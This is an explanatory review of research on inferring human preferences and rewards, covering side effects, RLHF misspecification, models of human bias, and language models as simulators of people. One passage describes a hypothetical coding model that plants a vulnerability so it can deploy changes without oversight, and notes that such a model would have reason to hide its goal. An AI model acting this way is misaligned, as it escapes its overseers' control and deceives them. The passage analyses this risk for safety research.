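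The robot failed to avoid the distant vase because the person would never have gone near it, so finding the vase intact was no evidence that they cared about it. When the robot was unsure where the person had started, it did avoid the vase, since it then considered histories in which they might have broken it. If the robot assumes far too long a history, it still learns what not to break, but it concludes that someone who picked only two apples in all that time can't want apples much.

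Mess is a more awkward problem for a cleaning robot. An untidy room is also the result of what its owner did, so the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even though the owner has just asked it to. Shah and colleagues added the stated and inferred rewards together with an adjustable weight. Shah and Krasheninnikov thought the robot should ideally point out the conflict and ask the owner. The method also misses things that people value but did not bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues considered this a minor gap for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

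All these robots had hand-chosen features and full knowledge of how their small worlds worked. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-chosen features with learned ones and trained networks to simulate likely histories backwards. A simulated cheetah learned to approximately balance on its front leg from a single snapshot, which included the speeds of its joints. The preferences it recovered came from another trained controller, though, not a person. Lindner and Shah did not expect their simple networks to be good enough for real robots.

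### From missing knowledge to the wrong target

By 2024, Dragan could ask Gemini whether a request to clean up included clearing away the house of cards, and Gemini could infer that the person probably cared about it. Dragan therefore worried instead about the training objective. Developers have no reliable way to build this knowledge into that objective, so they rely on human feedback, which may teach the model something else.

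Dragan illustrated this with a hypothetical example from Rohin Shah, who had worked on the house of cards at Berkeley and by then ran AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Developers reward a coding model whenever reviewers deploy one of its changes. Some of the changes have subtle faults that reviewers miss, so the reward model learns to favour changes that reviewers deploy, whether or not those changes do what people want. Later the developers trust the model enough to let it help with AI research, so they give it wider permissions for its experiments and stop checking every change. The highest-scoring action is now to plant a vulnerability in the company's code that lets the model deploy changes without oversight, and then to deploy many of them.

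Dragan agrees that a model clever enough to plan this would also realise that nobody wants it. People often raise this as an objection, but Dragan argues that it makes matters worse, because a model that pursues a goal it knows people would reject has a reason to hide what it is doing. A model that thought people wanted endless code changes would not hide them, so people would have many chances to correct it. The argument depends on whether the model can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike its training. Dragan calls this a big crux and thinks the risk is small if the model cannot.

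### Does rewording still change a model's answer?

If the model already knows what people want, developers could ask it and train on the answers. But Dragan had found that a model's answers can change depending on how it is asked. In that example, the model was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness were very costly to bring about. When asked to explain its answer, it said no because the happiness would be fake, but when asked for only a yes or no, it said yes.

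Later evidence suggests that how much a model's moral judgments shift depends on what changes in the prompt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits to a story changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% range of changes seen when the same prompt was repeated. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

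Changing the format of the question had the largest effect, and it is the closest match to Dragan's example. In a smaller sample, which varied where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict, only 67.6% of verdicts matched across the structured prompts. There were five possible verdicts, so some of the disagreements were about how to divide blame rather than complete reversals.

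Those models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten pairs of reworded dilemmas. Each model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both versions in at least nine pairs. Turning on step-by-step reasoning changed the usual verdict in 1 of 100 scenarios for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in up to 9 for the others.

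Ten pairs is a small test, but *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded prompts, including one about whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It found no statistically reliable shift in four models' priorities, although it compared average rates, so reversals in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Simple rewording now looks like a smaller problem than it did in Dragan's example. There is less evidence on how newer models respond to changes of format or point of view, where older models were least stable.

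A model's answers can be stable and still be bad. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, using its own judgements of which arguments were better. After training, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But when each side of the same conflict told the story, the model still sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Developers who tested only for consistency would have counted this as an improvement.

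### Training on what the model already knows

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, attempted the step that Dragan said was missing. They asked a pretrained model to label examples, such as which of two answers is more helpful, and searched for the set of labels that fitted together best:

score = α · Σ log P(label | example, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

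The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all reflect one concept the model has already learned. Labeling A better than B and also B better than A would be a contradiction. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises them one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

Wen and colleagues used a version of this method with the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 comparisons. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. On average the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so faults that reward models share could have gone undetected.

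The method also works for moral judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to four open models. The labels it produced agreed with crowdsourced judgements about everyday norms at least 81% of the time, and training on them worked about as well as training on human labels. The models did worst at judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant or useful, where two of the smaller ones reached only 60%.

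This approach can recover only what pretraining has supplied. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the method predicted that person's choices no better than random guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: such methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates the data. Most people would want a house of cards left standing, so general knowledge is enough to protect it. Lindner and Shah also mention a business card with chewing gum on it, which could be rubbish or a keepsake. General knowledge can't settle which, but knowing whether the card was in a bin or in a frame would help. The reasoning behind simulating the past is therefore still useful, even if a language model can apply it without working through every possible history.

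Developers also need the model to report its knowledge honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that reports its beliefs and one that reports whatever evaluators would accept may behave identically throughout training. Such training may still produce an honest agent, and they also show that correct feedback can encourage honest answers in some circumstances.

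### What pretraining leaves unsolved

For the house of cards, pretraining has largely removed the problem the robot researchers were solving. Shah and colleagues needed hand-chosen features and a complete model of a small room to establish that a vase mattered, while a language model has learned this from text, along with facts about lava.

The lava result holds up better because it concerns the training target, regardless of what the system knows. Human feedback can't penalise something that never came up in training. Dragan gives a modern equivalent, admittedly close to science fiction, in which a reward model favours users' happiness. Years later, new science makes it possible to build glasses that make everything look wonderful, which training never penalised. Longer tasks and new kinds of action could create similar gaps in training.

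Dragan adds features that are good in small amounts and harmful in large ones, such as persuasion or seeking power. Suppose the answers in training contain between zero and two units of persuasion, and raters prefer the more persuasive ones. One reward function that fits this feedback gives a point for every unit. Another fits equally well but gives a point for each of the first two units and subtracts one for each unit after that. An answer with ten units would score +10 on the first and −6 on the second. Standard RLHF would keep only one of these functions, while a system that kept both and planned for the worst case would stop at two units.

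This is why Dragan wants models to keep a distribution over reward functions. The distribution helps only if it includes a function that rises and then falls. The robots in the lava experiment used only reward functions that gave each feature a fixed weight, so anything good in small amounts was better in large ones. Mindermann and colleagues partly overcame this limit with a system that could infer more complicated rewards from a designer's choices between simple ones. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete account of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses.

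Dragan concedes that a distribution does not help with systematically biased feedback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that a designer's mistakes were random and left biased ones to later work. In the coding example, reviewers consistently approve code with faults they cannot see. Each approval counts as further evidence for the wrong reward function, so the distribution narrows around that function and the system becomes more certain of it.

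The model's own knowledge might help here, since it does not come from those reviewers. Wen and colleagues found that training on the model's own labels for helpfulness and harmlessness worked better than training on labels from individual crowdworkers. But because the test took the majority vote of four people as the right answer, it can show only that a model's judgement is less erratic than one rater's, not that it would correct a mistake most raters make.

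## Simulated people with biases

When most people make the same mistake in the same direction, psychologists call it a bias. The noisy-rational model cannot represent biases because it treats every error as random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses it. The student has underestimated how long the work would take, as people usually do. A robot that attributed the delay to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

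In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much such biases matter for reward inference. They used simulated people because an experimenter can't choose a volunteer's biases and has no independent way of knowing what the volunteer really wants.

### Eight ways to plan badly

Chan and colleagues began with the Bellman equation, the standard description of a perfect planner:

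V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state s, the total reward the planner can expect from there on. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The reward for the step is r, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The planner starts with rough guesses for the values and recalculates each one from the others. It repeats this calculation, called the Bellman update, until the values settle, then takes the action with the highest value.

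By altering one part of the update at a time, Chan and colleagues produced eight kinds of biased planner:

| Part of the update | Alteration | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Use the noisy-rational formula instead | Random error |
| Probabilities | Raise each to a power n and rescale | Too much or too little faith in one's control over events |
| Probabilities | Inflate those of good outcomes, or of bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
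| Rewards | Compress large amounts and give losses a separate weight | Loss aversion and insensitivity to scale |
| Adding up rewards | Count mainly the most intense moment | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| γ | Lower it | Short-sightedness |
| Number of updates | Stop after h steps | Short-sightedness with a fixed horizon |
| Discounting | Make it steep at first and gentle later | Hyperbolic discounting, a model of giving in to temptation |

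They tested these planners in three kinds of environment. The first was a set of 20 randomly generated worlds with ten states and two actions each. The second was a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes and two squares that gave rewards. In the third, a simulated driver had to merge between two slower cars. A simulated robot watched the planners' behaviour and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function. Its score was the log loss, which is −log of the probability it finally gave the true reward function, so lower scores are better.

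### Mistaking a biased person for a rational one

The robot did far worse when it treated a biased person as noisy-rational than when it knew the bias. Sometimes it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. In the random worlds and the driving task, the robot's performance depended much more on whether it used the right human model than on which bias the person had.

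The path and the lawn show how this happens. Suppose a locked gate now stands on the far side of the lawn, so anyone who crosses the grass has to come back and take the path. For someone who cares only about time, the lawn route now scores −11: −3 each way and −5 for the path. A person in a hurry forgets the gate and sets off across the grass. The robot assumes that people think ahead, so it favours any reward function that makes this trip worthwhile. One hypothesis is that the person enjoys walking on grass and gains 4 points from each crossing, which raises the lawn's score to −3, above the path's −5. If β is 1 and the robot at first thought this as likely as the person caring only about time, it becomes 99.7% sure that the person enjoys the grass. A robot that knew the person had forgotten the gate would have ended at 53%, up from 50%.

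Chan and colleagues also found that the robot's model of the human doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of a robot that knew the person was short-sighted but used the wrong one of the two formulas for short-sightedness.

### How a bias can reveal more

The second finding was that, with enough data, a robot that knew a person's bias could often learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. This surprised Chan and colleagues, who had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

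In the driving task, short-sightedness made drivers' behaviour depend on what they wanted. The robot had to work out which of four possible values described how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two other cars in all four cases. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but if they cared a great deal, they tried to overtake the car in front by going off the road.

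| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Guessing evenly among the four possibilities would give a log loss of 1.386, so the robot learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver.

The general measure is mutual information. Write d(θ) for the behaviour that a planner d produces when the person's wants are θ:

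I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

H(θ) is the robot's initial uncertainty about what the person wants, and H(θ | d(θ)) is the average uncertainty that remains given how the person behaves. If every θ leads to the same behaviour, the two are equal and the robot learns nothing about what the person wants.

With the gate in place, a person who thinks ahead takes the path more than 99% of the time, whether or not they mind walking on the grass. Seeing them take it therefore leaves the robot 50% sure that they mind the grass. Someone who forgets the gate chooses as in the original example, so seeing them take the path leaves the robot 88% sure that they mind the grass. One bit of information would settle whether a person minds the grass. A single walk by the forgetful person provides about 0.47 bits, compared with about 0.001 bits for the person who thinks ahead.

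Chan and colleagues proved that biased behaviour can reveal a person's preferences completely when rational behaviour would reveal nothing about them. Even random noise can have this effect. In one proof, a person chooses between an action worth θ points, where θ is a positive whole number, and an action worth nothing. A rational person always takes the points, so their choices reveal nothing about the size of θ. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 takes them 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so an observer who knew the exact frequency could work out θ. In practice, it would take dozens of choices to tell 88% from 95%.

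RLHF relies on the same effect. Raters' choices vary when two answers are similar in quality and agree when one is clearly better. A reward model can use this difference to learn how much better one answer is than another, whereas it could learn only a ranking from perfectly consistent choices.

Chan and colleagues compared each bias with rationality at the bias's most favourable setting. In the random worlds, every bias except the one based on loss aversion improved inference more than rationality did at that setting, but many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. A rough human model was often enough to beat the noisy-rational assumption, but they say a robot needs a precise one to gain from the bias. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, but did not test this on real people.

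### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the bias

The robots in these experiments either knew the bias or had a good idea of it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that a robot cannot work out the bias from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

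Take someone who always walks along the path. At least three accounts fit:

| What the person wants | How the person plans | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| To be on the path | Picks the action that scores highest | Takes the path |
| To be off the path | Picks the action that scores lowest | Takes the path |
| Nothing | Takes the path whatever the rewards are | Takes the path |

The noisy-rational formula has the same ambiguity. It depends on β · R, which stays the same if β and R both change sign. Only the assumption that β is positive rules out a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want. More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the robot knows what the person would do in every situation, and the three accounts predict the same behavior in all of them.

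Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three accounts in the table add only a few instructions to a program for the behaviour, which puts them among the simplest that fit. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer but don't prove it. But their point about reversed wants doesn't depend on this, because changing the sign of both the true reward function and the true planner produces an account of about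 the same length.

Such a tie would do no harm in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. But the tie matters for a robot that acts on a person's wants, because the robot would do opposite things under the first two rows of the table.

Nobody seriously believes the second row, and a robot can exclude it by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one that no observation can supply. They think people share many such assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational. But assuming that people are generally competent doesn't settle less absurd cases. In their example, Alice matches Bob's bet at poker. She may want money and think, from the cards, that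 she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both explanations make her competent, but their reward functions are exact opposites for this hand.

### What counts as a mistake

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only had to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants, and Christiano thought even this simplified problem was wide open.

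A more accurate model makes better predictions, but a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes, so a machine that follows it can only imitate the person. To do better, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and improving the model's accuracy doesn't identify them. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". He accepted that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

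One proposed answer is that many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that this idea, known as resource rationality, may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because it gives an independent reason to expect some errors and not others. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas, but thought they were extremely difficult to apply and objected that these ideas depend on human goals being roughly the same as evolution's.

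An observer can also intervene instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who choose repeatedly between options and learn from the results. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a diner remembers 40% of the bad meals as good. That diner behaves exactly like an unbiased diner whose restaurant serves a good meal 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two diners it is watching.

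The observer can do better by arranging a run of failures. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a user with a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The proof covers confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence, but the test can fail for a bias of fixed strength. The test would also require an AI system to deliberately spoil some of its users' results.

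### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias along with the reward. This is impossible without assumptions, so they made two. The first was that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. For the second, they tried two alternatives: either the robot is given the person's reward for some of the tasks, or the person is close to rational.

They simulated 12 kinds of person moving around 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some were overconfident or underconfident, and half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate the way each one planned. In the version with known rewards, it trained on 7,000 examples and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. Shah and colleagues compared it with the same kind of network trained to assume a rational or noisy-rational person, and with an exact planning algorithm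 that assumed a rational one. The figures show how much of the maximum reward a robot would earn by acting on what it inferred:

| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumes rational | Network, assumes rational | Network, assumes noisy-rational | Network, learns the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Gives in to temptation | 96.1% | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Noisy-rational | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
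| Gives in to temptation, with noise | 47.7% | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9% | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

Among the networks, learning the bias worked best on average, and the version that assumed near-rationality averaged about 86%. But Shah and colleagues emphasised the drawback of using a network at all. With people who made no random errors, the exact planner usually did better than the networks, even when its assumption about those people was wrong, though it did poorly with people who did make random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that robots would need a middle way between learning everything from data and relying on known biases.

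A further test shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. In the version without known rewards, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a rational planner. When they skipped this step, the network and the rewards it inferred predicted a rational person's moves on altered maps more accurately than before, and more accurately than the version with known rewards (72.4% compared with 62.0%). Yet a robot acting on those inferred rewards would have earned only 2.6% of the maximum, so the system that best predicted the person's moves had learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

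Later work has gone back to modelling one known kind of bias at a time. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models limits on attention.

### Language models as models of people

Language models already contain a good deal of information about people, so they might supply the model of human behavior that the robots lacked. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well language models predict what people do. They compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned model from the same developer, trained further, typically with RLHF or a similar method.

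The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds. In one, players bargained over a sum of money that lost value each round. In another, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale. The others were price negotiations and two classic games of cooperation and coordination. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history so far, and read off the probability it assigned to each possible decision. They then measured how closely these probabilities tracked what people did, leaving out pairs of models in which either rarely gave a valid answer or both predicted poorly.

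| Type of decision | Pairs where the base model predicted better | Pairs where the aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated cooperation and coordination | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot textbook games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in repeated games. They also won by about five to one when both models received identical prompts, so prompt format does not explain the result. The aligned models did better in one-shot games and lotteries. The same reversal occurred within the repeated games. In bargaining, aligned models won the first round by 61 to 32, and base models won the later rounds by 82 to 4.

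Shapira and colleagues think that alignment training shifts a model from what people do towards what people approve of. In theory, RLHF produces a model of this form:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / c)

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability of producing x, r(x) is the reward model's score, and c sets how strongly training penalises straying from the base model. Raters tend to favour fair and sensible behaviour, so training makes bluffing and revenge less likely, although people do both once they have earlier rounds to respond to. In one-shot games, people play closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it. The aligned models' predictions were also closer to this equilibrium than the base models' predictions were.

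The human players in these repeated games faced language models, though most did not know it. All the models had openly available weights, so the comparison does not cover the strongest commercial systems. But the base models' advantage grew with size, so the results give no reason to expect it to disappear in larger models.

A much larger data set supports the same conclusion. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Training a base model to follow instructions, to reason or to handle images made it worse at predicting these responses. The average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but they have grown in newer models. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the effect rose from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

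Binz and colleagues found this loss in every area they examined, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that aligned models did better on some tasks. The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the difference. For one-shot games and lotteries, Shapira and colleagues checked whether predictions rose and fell with the share of people who made a choice. Binz and colleagues scored the probability a model gave to each person's actual response, which penalises overconfidence. Overconfidence can't fully explain the loss they found, because the trained models' best guesses were also less accurate.

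Other studies describe the errors chat models make when they simulate people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that some models chose almost deterministically by expected value in a gambling task where people's choices varied. In terms of the noisy-rational model, their β was too high. Telling a model to behave like a person can cause the opposite error. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models instructed to act as human participants showed biases on problems where real participants had none. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that such problems are inherent in chat models and that developers should simulate users with base models.

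Reward inference usually concerns a particular person, and models are even weaker at predicting individuals. Binz and colleagues gave models details such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire results, but this hardly changed the models' predictions. What the person has said seems to help more. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making* found that including an earlier conversation raised accuracy on one problem from 47% to 63%. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), which used long records of real behaviour, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55, and people who attempted the same predictions did substantially better.

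Language models simulate people more accurately when they are trained directly on human behaviour. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a language model trained on earlier psychology experiments, beat its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on new kinds of task. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and published experimental results. It predicted individuals' answers with an accuracy of 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. The general-purpose models also greatly overestimated the effects of experiments, partly because their simulated participants were too similar.

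For a developer who wants a human model, a base model or one trained on human behaviour is therefore a better choice than a chat assistant. When asked what a person would do, chat assistants tend to describe what a sensible person ought to do, and Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as sensible is very damaging.

### Predicting people and knowing what they want

Even a perfect version of Chiron would only be the table that Christiano imagined. It would predict that the graduate student will miss the deadline, but it wouldn't establish whether the student minds. The grid experiments showed that a system can get better at predicting what people do while failing to infer what they want.

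Language models have evidence that the robots lacked. People write about their regrets, give each other advice and describe certain habits as mistakes. This writing contains many of the shared normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said no one could extract from behaviour, so a model that has learned from it might be able to distinguish the student's error from the student's wishes.

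A model may know that something is a mistake and still be influenced by it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two currencies of equal value, and said that people preferred 12 units of the first to 11 of the second. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this isn't evidence that people like the first currency more. Both models still favoured it in their own choices. They also copied loss aversion from scientific abstracts that described it as a bias, and showed more of it when the abstracts reported more. These are old models, and the study tested their own choices, not their judgements about what other people want.

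The written evidence also has gaps. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which choice was rational. A model that learned what counts as a mistake from such judgements would still need a way to choose between them.

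## How wrong a model of the human may be

Every human model in use is false to some degree, and researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone exactly how a person departs from it. The practical question is whether a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. If it can cause a catastrophic one, Hong and colleagues write, reward learning "seems ill-fated", because nobody will ever have a perfect model of people.

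To measure how wrong a model is, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal for every action. It grows when the person often takes actions to which the model gives a low probability.

Suppose the robot watching the path and the lawn now has to estimate w, the points a person loses by walking on the grass. The path still scores −5 and the lawn scores −3 − w, so with β = 1 the robot's model predicts that someone whose w is 4 will take the path 88% of the time. This person also has a habit of using the path, which adds 0.44 points to its appeal regardless of w, so they take it 92% of the time. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices is about 0.008. After many walks, the robot mistakes the habit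 for a stronger dislike of walking on grass and estimates w at 4.44, which is close to the true value of 4.

### A tiny error in the worst place

Hong and colleagues proved that this reassuring pattern can fail when actions are continuous, as with the direction and force of a push. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, in every situation and for every reward, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two settings of the reward's parameters.

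In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People whose θ is near 0 like low numbers, and people whose θ is near 1 like high ones. The robot sees a person pick 1 once and infers that their θ is close to 1. This person's θ is actually close to 0, but they are fixated on an extremely narrow band around 1, where each number is about a billion times more likely to be picked than the model predicts. The band can be so narrow that the person rarely picks a number in it, which keeps the KL divergence tiny.

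Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice. The error has to fall on exactly the actions in the data, while nearby actions remain very improbable. A natural bias would usually affect similar actions in similar ways. The construction also depends on continuous actions, because a discrete option like the path can't be made arbitrarily narrow.

### When small errors stay small

Their second main result is a guarantee that holds if both the person's behaviour and the robot's model of it are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least an amount c, so it can never dip and rise again. Hong and colleagues' intuition is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never switch them to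 vanilla.

The guarantee is then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

where θ* is the true setting of the parameters and θ̃ the inferred one. The first average is over the data sets the person might produce, and the second is over the situations they actually encounter.

The reason is easiest to see when the robot has plenty of data. No reward can predict the person better than a perfect description of their behaviour, and the true reward, combined with the slightly wrong human model, falls short of that description by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred reward can therefore fit the data better than the true one by at most that amount. Log-concavity makes the fit worsen by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the inferred reward, so the true reward must be close to it. In the grass example, if w can be anything from 0 to 5, c is about 0.03 and the theorem bounds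 the error at 0.74, compared with an actual error of 0.44.

The guarantee weakens as c shrinks, which happens when people's choices are nearly certain. Someone with a w of 6.6 should take the path 99% of the time. If they take it 99.9% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.007, slightly less than before, but the robot estimates w at 8.9, an error about five times as large.

Quite simple problems can violate log-concavity. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. If the robot sees the person go up, θ could be low or high, and a slight error in the human model could switch the robot's inference from one to the other.

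They also bounded the KL divergence for two of the biases from the last section, false beliefs about how the world responds and short-sightedness. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 for the model and 0.97 for the person, the bound is 167. It shows that the divergence must shrink to zero as the bias does, but it is too loose to be useful in a case like this.

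### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of natural biases. They began with three small grids in which a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 point or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The robot had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too keen on the distant goal, and others were short-sighted and too keen on the nearby square. In every grid, the error in the inferred value was small when the KL divergence was small.

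The same held in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from how the craft flew. One kind of simulated player misjudged the effect of the engines, and another was still learning the game.

For the test with real people, ten demonstrators played a version with simpler controls, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their combined play. The demonstrators tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot's model of the human started as a near-perfect player and was changed in stages to be more like the imitation policy. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did, and a small error in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

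These results support the optimistic view for this kind of task, but each experiment had only one unknown number. The human models in the last test were blends of a near-perfect player and the policy learned from people, so increasing the learned policy's share moved the model straight towards the right answer. Researchers trying to improve a human model don't have a known answer to move towards, and they may correct one error while adding another.

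### Judging a reward by what it recommends

Skalse and Abate reached a more mixed conclusion by asking a different question. In their 2023 paper, the learner has unlimited data on what a person does, and the reward could be any function. They count an inferred reward as correct if it makes the same behaviour optimal as the true reward. A stricter standard requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the same order as the true reward does.

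A learner that assumes people behave optimally tolerates no misspecification, even by the looser standard. The noisy-rational model tolerates much more. It identifies the right optimal behaviour whenever the person takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often. That condition excludes many of the biased people in the last section, such as the one who usually forgets the locked gate and so picks the worse route.

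By the stricter standard, the only acceptable error in the noisy-rational model is a wrong β, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to analyze slightly mistaken experts, and finds that the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own. The analysis works only if the expert's choices contain some randomness.

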